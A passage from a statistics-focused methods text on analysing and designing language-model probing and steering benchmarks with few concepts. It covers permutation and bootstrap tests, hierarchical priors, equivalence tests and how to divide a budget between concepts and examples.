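The same idea works for across-concept prediction. If a predictor is unrelated to the outcome, every way of matching the K outcomes to the K concepts is equally likely. The p value is the share of matchings that give a rank correlation at least as strong as the observed one. There are 362,880 matchings for nine concepts and about 479 million for twelve. For twelve, a random sample of 10,000 or more is enough. Without ties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.70 with nine concepts, or 0.59 with twelve, to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

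This test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the concepts are exchangeable when the predictor is useless. It also tests only one hypothesis, and choosing the wrong one can change the conclusion. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used six types of question about a strategy game to study whether more capable language models make worse long-range forecasts. Before looking at the correlations, they classified four types as prone to sudden decline. More capable models did worse on those four types and better on the other two.

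Merrill and colleagues give this pattern a probability of 1/64, which is right if each of the six signs is an independent coin flip. But the classification is meant to show where the reversal happens. If four of six types show a reversal, four types picked at random will match them one time in 15 (6.7%), which isn't significant. Six groups can therefore establish little alone, though Merrill and colleagues also have evidence from several other datasets.

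### Regressions on individual texts

Sometimes the question requires text-level data. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a probe makes more errors on longer texts. Regressing the errors on length gives a slope, and cluster-robust standard errors allow the errors within each concept to be related in any way. With a single centred predictor x and residuals u, the basic formula is

Var(slope) = Σ_k (Σ_i x_ki u_ki)² / (Σ_k Σ_i x_ki²)².

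The inner sum adds the products for all texts of concept k before squaring, so errors in the same direction within a concept reinforce each other. The formula assumes that different concepts are independent. Most software multiplies this variance by a factor close to K/(K−1), and economists call the result CV1.

A more cautious version, CV3, drops one concept at a time, refits the regression and calculates

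Var(slope) = (K−1)/K × Σ_k (slope without concept k − full slope)².

For the mean of the nine scores, CV1 and CV3 both give a standard error of 0.044, the same value used in the t interval. The two estimators differ in real regressions, where concepts vary in size and in their values of x. Simulations reviewed by MacKinnon and colleagues suggest that CV3 is usually the most reliable version.

All these methods become less reliable with few clusters. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated data with few clusters (five to thirty). Standard tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time could do so 10% of the time. Bootstrap versions brought the rate back to about 5%.

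Their best-known procedure is the wild cluster bootstrap. To test whether length matters, it works as follows:

1. Fit the regression without length, so that the hypothesis of no effect holds, and keep the residuals.
2. For each concept, flip a coin. On heads, keep all its residuals, and on tails, reverse the signs of all of them.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to make an artificial dataset.
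4. Fit the full regression to it and calculate the t statistic for length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The p value is the share of artificial t statistics that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the only quantity to estimate is the mean difference between two probes, the wild cluster bootstrap is the same as the sign-flip test, with the same 512 combinations for nine concepts. Webb's variant draws each concept's multiplier from six values instead of two, which gives about ten million combinations. This makes the p value less coarse, but the data still come from nine concepts.

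MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running the wild cluster bootstrap in nearly all cases, but its accuracy falls as the clusters become fewer and less alike. They advise checking the result against other methods when there are 12 or fewer clusters, even if they are equal in size. Unequal clusters are a bigger problem. In one simulation with half the data in a single cluster, conventional cluster-robust tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters.

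Comparisons between types of concept, such as two abstract concepts and seven concrete ones, are the riskiest. When only one cluster (here, one concept) has the property of interest, the usual clustered standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild cluster bootstrap is instead too conservative and almost never rejects the null hypothesis. MacKinnon and colleagues consider any comparison with six or fewer clusters on one side a cause for concern, which includes every comparison that splits twelve or fewer concepts into two groups.

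For this kind of comparison, a researcher can instead reassign the label "abstract" to every possible pair of concepts. With two abstract concepts out of nine, there are 36 pairs, so the smallest one-sided p value is 1/36, or 2.8%. With only one abstract concept, the smallest p value is 1/9, or 11%, so no result can be significant.

Economists also use placebo regressions to check an analysis. They add a randomly generated predictor, test it, and repeat this many times. In a probing benchmark, the predictor could be a random value assigned to each concept and shared by all its texts. If the predictor is significant in much more than 5% of the tests, the standard errors are too small.

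### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model estimates the individual concepts and their overall distribution together. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, writes out the basic version, which in the notation used here is

y_k ~ Normal(θ_k, s²), θ_k ~ Normal(μ, σ_b²).

Here θ_k is the concept's true score and s is the standard deviation of its sampling error. For given values of μ and σ_b, the best estimate of θ_k is

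(1−B) y_k + B μ, where B = s²/(s² + σ_b²).

This is partial pooling, because the estimate lies between the concept's own score and the overall mean. With 1,000 texts per concept, B is about 1% in the nine-score example, and the estimates hardly move. With 30 texts, B would be 26%, and a score of 0.52 would become 0.59. Pooling is useful when concepts have few texts or unequal numbers of them, and makes almost no difference when every concept has many texts.

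The model also needs a prior for σ_b, and the choice matters when there are few concepts. The next table shows 95% margins for the nine-score example and for twelve concepts with the same standard deviation.

| Prior for σ_b | Mean, K = 9 | Mean, K = 12 | One new concept, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal with scale 0.05 | ±0.075 | ±0.067 | ±0.24 |
| None (ordinary t interval) | ±0.102 | ±0.084 | ±0.32 |
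| Uniform on σ_b | ±0.111 | ±0.089 | ±0.35 |
| Uniform on σ_b² | ±0.125 | ±0.095 | ±0.39 |

Under the half-normal prior in the top row, σ_b is very probably below 0.1. That assumption makes the interval for the mean a quarter narrower than the t interval, even though the observed spread of the nine scores is 0.13.

Gelman analysed test-coaching programmes in eight schools, about as many groups as a small probing benchmark has. The inverse-gamma prior, a popular choice meant to be uninformative, strongly constrained the estimated spread between schools. Gelman recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation, or a half-t prior when there are few groups, and advised against a uniform prior on the variance.

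Recommendations have varied since then. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for the half-Cauchy, a member of the half-t family, as the default. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), recommends a half-normal with a scale of 1. On the AUROC scale, where σ_b cannot exceed 0.5, that prior is nearly flat. On the logit scale, where the nine scores have a standard deviation of 0.79, it is somewhat more informative.

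In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size. This model gives each group of questions its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d, where a higher d means more similar groups. The simulated data came from the model's own priors, uniform for θ and Gamma(1,1) for d, which gave it an advantage. In further tests with mismatched priors, its coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal-theory intervals.

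Copying those priors would be a mistake in the nine-score example. If the scores were accuracies, a spread of 0.13 would correspond to a d of about 9, and the prior assigns a probability of about 1 in 7,000 to values that high. The most likely spread under the fitted model would be around 0.18.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also relies heavily on prior information in an example comparing two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the average difference in accuracy runs from −0.059 to 0.010. Because it includes zero, it fails to detect a real difference. The paper recommends a hierarchical model because prior information about the tasks can reduce the noise from the small one. This is reasonable for a claim about those three tasks, but results from three tasks provide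 very little evidence about a fourth.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study with five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted models with and without pooling across tasks and chose the pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation. In its usual form, this method leaves out one result at a time, so it tests how well a model predicts other participants' results on the same tasks, not results on new tasks.

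Hierarchical models account for the limit set by the number of groups. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) derives this limit for numerical guesses pooled from several language models, where it equals the variance between models divided by the number of models. The last column of the table above only applies the assumption that a tenth concept comes from the same normal distribution as the other nine; it adds no information about that concept.

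### Repeating every choice in every fold

If a researcher chooses a layer, a tuning parameter or a predictor from the data, nested leave-one-concept-out keeps the held-out concept out of that choice:

1. Hold out concept k.
2. Run leave-one-concept-out on the other K−1 concepts for every candidate layer, and pick the layer with the best mean.
3. Refit the probe at that layer on all K−1 concepts.
4. Score it on concept k, then move to the next concept.

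Each candidate layer takes 72 inner fits with nine concepts and 132 with twelve, which requires little compute for linear probes. The resulting scores measure the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ between folds. This choice is unreliable with so few concepts. If one layer is truly better than another by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across concepts, a comparison on eight concepts will pick the wrong layer about one time in eight. Researchers should therefore report the layer selected in each fold.

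To test whether the final score could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the data and repeat everything. For across-concept prediction, the steps are:

1. Run the complete analysis and record its final score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the concepts, leaving the predictors where they are.
3. Rerun the complete analysis, including every choice of layer or predictor, and record the score.
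4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 999 times. The p value is the number of shuffled scores at least as good as the real one, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

In the earlier case of 20 useless predictors and nine concepts, the best correlation reaches 0.70 about half the time. A predictor with that correlation has a p value of about 0.04 if it is tested alone, but about 0.5 if each shuffle repeats the search through all 20.

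In a transfer test, the researcher shuffles the positive and negative labels within each concept. If each negative is a rewritten positive, the shuffle should either swap the two labels in a pair or leave both unchanged. Even a very small p value is evidence only that the probe detects something in the benchmark's own concepts.

Shuffling also gives the correct baseline for a rule with no information, which is often not the obvious one. For numerical outcomes, the baseline should be a rule that predicts the mean of the other concepts, because its R² is below zero. Yes-or-no outcomes can be more misleading. If six of twelve concepts can be steered, a rule that predicts the majority label of the other eleven has an accuracy of 0%. If five of nine can be steered, the same rule averages 28% when it breaks ties at random. Always answering "steerable" would be right for 50% of the concepts in the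 first case and 56% in the second.

### Showing that there is no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two probes are equally good. Showing this takes an equivalence test:

1. Before looking at the results, choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, δ.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the mean difference across concepts.
3. Conclude that the probes are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.

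The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The procedure relies on the same assumptions as the t interval, and its result is meaningless if δ is chosen after seeing the scores.

With few concepts, δ has to be fairly large. Suppose the difference between two probes has a standard deviation of 0.05 across concepts. If the true mean difference is zero, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires a δ of about 0.054 with nine concepts and 0.045 with twelve. A researcher could rule out a large advantage for either probe, but not an advantage of 0.02.

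The method is almost useless for correlations with so few concepts. Athmaram and colleagues' correlation of 0.11 between word distinctiveness and steerability has a 90% interval from about −0.51 to 0.65. Even an observed correlation of zero would rule out only correlations stronger than about 0.59 with nine concepts, or 0.50 with twelve.

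## Designing a benchmark that can answer the question

Reducing the uncertainty that comes from having few concepts requires adding more concepts, since better analysis can only describe it. This is often affordable in a new benchmark, because a language model can write the labelled texts for less than a cent per concept.

### Dividing a budget between concepts and examples

Each new concept has a cost of its own, because someone has to define it, choose suitable negatives and check the labels. Let a be this cost measured in examples, so that a = 100 means that setting up a concept costs as much as labelling 100 texts. A benchmark with K concepts and m examples each then costs K(a + m). For a fixed total cost, the variance of the mean score is smallest when

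m = (σ_w/σ_b) × √a.

The total budget does not appear in this formula, so once each concept has m examples, any extra money should go to more concepts.

In the nine-score example, σ_w/σ_b is about 3.3, so the best m is 33 when a = 100. The table shows what is possible with the same budget.

| Examples per concept | Concepts | 95% margin for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | ±0.10 |
| 300 | 24 | ±0.056 |
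| 100 | 49 | ±0.039 |
| 33 | 74 | ±0.035 |
| 10 | 90 | ±0.039 |

Anything from 10 to 100 examples works almost equally well, so a rough guess at a is good enough. The upper end is better if individual concepts also matter. With 33 examples, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.075, so a concept with a true score of 0.66 could easily appear to be at chance. With 100 examples, the standard error falls to 0.043.

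In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of scores between and within concepts for FLAS, a method that trains one network to steer towards any concept described in words. They tested 100 held-out concepts with ten prompts each. A language model rated the steered responses, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. The standard deviation of the concept averages was 0.241, and the average standard deviation within a concept was 0.427. The first figure includes sampling error from averaging only ten prompts per concept, so the true between-concept spread is about √(0.241² − 0.427²/10), or 0.20.

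With these spreads, ten prompts per concept is the best choice if setting up a concept takes as much work as 22 prompts. But Jin and colleagues already had 500 held-out concepts, so using another one took almost no extra work. Two prompts for each of the 500 would have taken the same 1,000 responses and reduced the standard error from 0.024 to 0.016.

Researchers can also give some concepts more examples than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running each test question a few times to estimate how much its results vary, then dividing the remaining budget in proportion to the estimated standard deviations. In the nine-score example, this would give about 1,380 of the 9,000 texts to the hardest concept and 640 to the easiest. The sampling variance of the mean would fall by 5%, but sampling accounts for only 1% of the total variance, so the interval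 for concepts in general would hardly change.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger saving on a coding benchmark. Its method splits a budget between running new tasks and repeating old ones, and the median interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling at the same cost. This gain applies only to estimating an average over the benchmark's own tasks.

### How many concepts are enough

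To estimate a mean score within a given margin, a benchmark needs about (t × σ_b/margin)² concepts, where t is the cut-off from the t distribution. To detect a correlation r with 80% power, it needs about 3 + (2.80/z)² concepts, where z is Fisher's transformation of r. The table assumes that the concepts are unrelated and that each has many examples.

| Goal | Concepts needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% lower limit for one new concept, from ranks alone | 19 |
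| The mean score to within 0.05, if the spread is 0.13 | 29 |
| 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.5 | 29 |
| A lower 95% bound of 90% on the success rate, if all concepts succeed | 29 |
| The same with a bound of 95% | 59 |
| 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.3 | 85 |
| The mean score to within 0.025, if the spread is 0.13 | 107 |

Three of these goals happen to need 29 concepts, so 30 is a convenient target. Even with 29 concepts, though, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which is enough to show that a relationship exists but not to estimate its strength precisely.

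The second row also depends on knowing the spread. A nine-concept pilot only narrows the spread to between 0.09 and 0.25, which corresponds to anywhere from 15 to 99 concepts. A researcher could start with 30, estimate the spread again and then decide whether to add more. This is reasonably safe if the decision depends only on the spread, but adding concepts until a result becomes significant would produce false positives.

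Fewer concepts are enough when the claim is about a short, fixed list. If a researcher draws K concepts at random from a list of N, the standard error of the estimated mean is multiplied by √(1 − K/N). For a content policy with 60 categories, estimating the mean to within 0.05 would take 20 categories instead of 29. Qiu used a correction of this kind to predict an evaluation's precision before running it. Without the correction, the predictions were off by 13% to 35%.

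### Precision with hundreds of concepts

Jin and colleagues also tested FLAS on all 500 held-out concepts and compared the result with five subsets of 100. The mean over the full set was 1.003, with a standard deviation of 0.221 across concepts, and the subset means ranged from 0.994 to 1.023. Jin and colleagues describe the subsets as disjoint, but the subset means average 1.010, whereas five disjoint subsets of 100 would cover all 500 concepts and average 1.003. The subsets therefore probably overlap, which would make their means agree slightly better than those of disjoint subsets.

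The next table uses the same spread to calculate the margin for other numbers of concepts.

| Concepts | 95% margin for the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.16 |
| 20 | ±0.10 |
| 50 | ±0.063 |
| 100 | ±0.044 |
| 500 | ±0.019 |

Ten concepts would probably have been enough to show that FLAS beats ordinary prompting on the smaller of two Gemma models, but they would not have been enough for most of the comparisons between versions of FLAS. With 100 concepts, eight changes to the method made a significant difference. With ten, each t statistic would be smaller by a factor of about 3.2, and only two of the eight differences would be expected to remain significant.

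Even 100 concepts are too few to settle one of the main comparisons. On the larger Gemma model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. If the spread is similar on this model, the difference of 0.022 is only half the margin of error for a single mean. A paired comparison would help, but the prompting score comes from earlier work that did not publish its list of held-out concepts. Publishing that list would take little effort and would let later researchers test their methods on the same concepts.

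For some methods, the number of training concepts matters as much as the number of test concepts. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 9, 500, 1,862, 5,458 and about 16,000 concepts, and its score on held-out concepts rose at every step. With nine training concepts, most scores were close to zero, so a leave-one-concept-out test on nine concepts would have suggested that FLAS cannot generalise. This is less of a worry for a linear probe, which has thousands of parameters, compared with 98 million for FLAS. Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot probes stopped improving after about three training tasks.

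### Ready-made concept sets

The 16,000 concepts come from AxBench, for which Wu and colleagues released a set of 500 concepts, Concept500, and a larger set, Concept16K. They reported a cost of about $0.008 per concept for 144 examples, half of them positive, which comes to about $130 for 16,000 concepts. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) describes a later version with texts of 128 tokens instead of 64.

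The concepts are descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features picked from a large dictionary. Another language model then writes a short description of each feature. This makes it cheap to get thousands of concepts, but they are an unusual sample:

- Many descriptions are about particular words or symbols, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, while a user may care more about broad properties such as deception.
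- Some are near-duplicates, as in Fan and colleagues' list. Jin and colleagues' examples include both "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation".
- Every concept corresponds to a feature that an autoencoder found, so the list leaves out properties that the model represents poorly or not at all. Success rates are likely to be higher than for concepts chosen without looking inside the model.

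The concepts' positive labels also share no common meaning, so the concepts can be used for across-concept prediction but not to test whether a probe, such as a truth probe, transfers between them.

The source of a benchmark's concepts can change how methods rank. AxBench found that sparse autoencoder features steer poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the features' automatic descriptions with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their own posts, such as "baseball". It matched tags to features and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that had scored far higher in AxBench. Prompting improved too, possibly because the tags are easier to understand. The tags do not explain the whole gain, because the selected features steered better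 than random ones even with their original descriptions.

A benchmark can use fewer concepts for tests that need more compute. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which compared 23 steering methods and baselines. They ran tests of side effects that need little compute, such as multiple-choice knowledge questions, on all 500 concepts, and more demanding ones, such as mathematics problems, on a fixed subset of 50. They limited full fine-tuning to at most 20 concepts in any test. Using the same 50 concepts for the other methods allows paired comparisons. The results for fine-tuning are much less certain, particularly in a test across languages, where only 13 of its concepts were suitable.

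### Sampling from a defined list

A large set of concepts does not help much if nobody can say what it is a sample of. Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, set a good example from neuroscience. They wanted to decode the meaning of any word from a brain scan, but could fit only about 200 words into a scanning session. They started from a basic vocabulary of about 30,000 words, represented each word by 300 numbers based on the words it occurs with, and grouped the words into 200 clusters. They dropped 20 clusters that were hard to interpret and picked one representative word from each of the remaining 180.

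The decoder then learned from 170 of the 180 words at a time and predicted the meanings of the other ten. Given two scans and the two words that had prompted them, it matched the scans to the words correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pereira and colleagues also checked how well their words covered the 300 dimensions. They counted a word as representing a dimension if its value on that dimension was among the most extreme 10% of the vocabulary. Every dimension had at least five such words, and the median was 16. But 180 words drawn at random would have averaged 18 per dimension, so these counts are no evidence that clustering covered the space better than a random draw.

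Choosing the words by hand is a weakness for statistical purposes. A typical member of a cluster may be easier to decode than a random one, and the rank argument requires random draws. A probing benchmark could keep the clusters and change the last step:

1. Write down the list of eligible concepts, with rules for excluding any of them.
2. Group the concepts into families, by judgement or by clustering their descriptions.
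3. Draw the same number of concepts at random from each family.
4. Publish the list, the families and every exclusion, with its reason.

If the sample includes every family on the list, differences between families don't add to the uncertainty about the list's mean. Suppose the 60 policy categories form ten families of six, and half of the variance in scores lies between families. Drawing two categories from each family gives a margin of about 0.037, compared with 0.050 for drawing 20 categories from the whole list.

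### Balanced families

More often, the families in a benchmark are a sample, and users will bring concepts from new families. The number of families then matters more than the number of concepts. The table assumes 30 concepts with a spread of 0.13, again with half of the variance between families.

| Families | Concepts per family | 95% margin for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | ±0.24 |
| 5 | 6 | ±0.12 |
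| 10 | 3 | ±0.08 |
| 15 | 2 | ±0.06 |
| 30 | 1 | ±0.05 |

Thirty unrelated concepts give the most precise mean, but comparing held-out concepts with held-out families requires at least two concepts per family. Fifteen families of two are a good compromise. Equal family sizes keep one large family from dominating the mean and avoid the problems that cluster-robust tests have with unequal groups.

With only twelve concepts, six families of two are better than four families of three. The margin is about 0.12 instead of 0.17, and a sign-flip test needs at least six families to reach significance at the 5% level.

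### A reserved set, opened once

Leave-one-concept-out scores stop being a fair test once researchers have used them to improve the method. Researchers can avoid this by setting some concepts aside at the start, making every choice using the others, and then scoring the reserved concepts once.

Similarly, Pereira and colleagues' funding agency prepared 72 short passages on 24 topics, and the team handed over the finished decoder before scanning people reading the passages. The decoder distinguished sentences on different topics 85% of the time and sentences from the same passage 70% of the time. These figures were slightly higher than in an earlier experiment with the team's own passages, so there was no sign that the decoder had been tuned to familiar material.

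The number of reserved concepts determines the precision of the final result. A benchmark should have about 41 concepts in total if it needs a margin of 0.05 on the reserved concepts and uses another twelve for development. The rank argument is also exact for the reserved concepts if they are exchangeable with a new concept, because one fixed probe scores them all.

Two recent studies show how held-out concepts can become a weaker test. Jafari and colleagues divided their concepts into 75% for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing, fixed all settings beforehand and scored a sample of the test set once. However, the same instructions appear in all three parts, so this test covers new concepts only with familiar instructions, and they relied on other benchmarks to test new instructions. Jin and colleagues removed 500 concepts before training but used the same 100 of them for every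 comparison between versions of FLAS. Their main version did not score highest, so there is little sign that they chose it by its score on these concepts, but the 100 concepts are no longer an untouched test set.

### When only nine to twelve concepts exist

A benchmark cannot always reach thirty concepts. A policy may ban only nine kinds of content, or each concept may need labels from experts. Setting some concepts aside is then of little use, because if three are reserved and a probe succeeds on all of them, the lower 95% bound on its success rate is still only 37%.

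Any money left over should go to more varied texts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between test questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the method added questions first and tried new prompt wordings once it had used every question. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving when they ran out. A probing study that has used every available concept can likewise add texts from other generators, templates and sources, which makes each concept's score less dependent on one writer's habits.

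Researchers should claim only what their results support. In the nine-score example, they could write that the probe ranked texts well on six topics from a named source, less well on two and at about chance on one, and make no claim about other topics.

Researchers can get stronger evidence from the same data by writing down an expected score for each concept before running the test, along with a reason, such as the concept having no close relative in the training set. If a researcher names the three concepts that will score lowest out of nine, the chance of getting all three right by guessing is 1 in 84. Getting at least two right is much weaker evidence, because guessing would achieve it 23% of the time. The researcher can also check whether the expected scores are more accurate than a rule that predicts each concept's score as the mean of the others. A close match between expected and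 actual scores supports the researcher's explanation of when the probe works, which can be more useful than the average score for judging a tenth concept.

The researcher should report failed concepts separately, using a definition of failure fixed beforehand. For the concept that scored 0.52, the report would include the interval (about 0.48 to 0.56), some of the misranked texts and the score of a text-only baseline. The researcher should also train a probe on that concept's own examples. If this probe works on new texts, the model represents the concept, but training on the other eight concepts did not produce a probe that could find it. If this probe fails too, the labels may be poor, or the model may not represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read.
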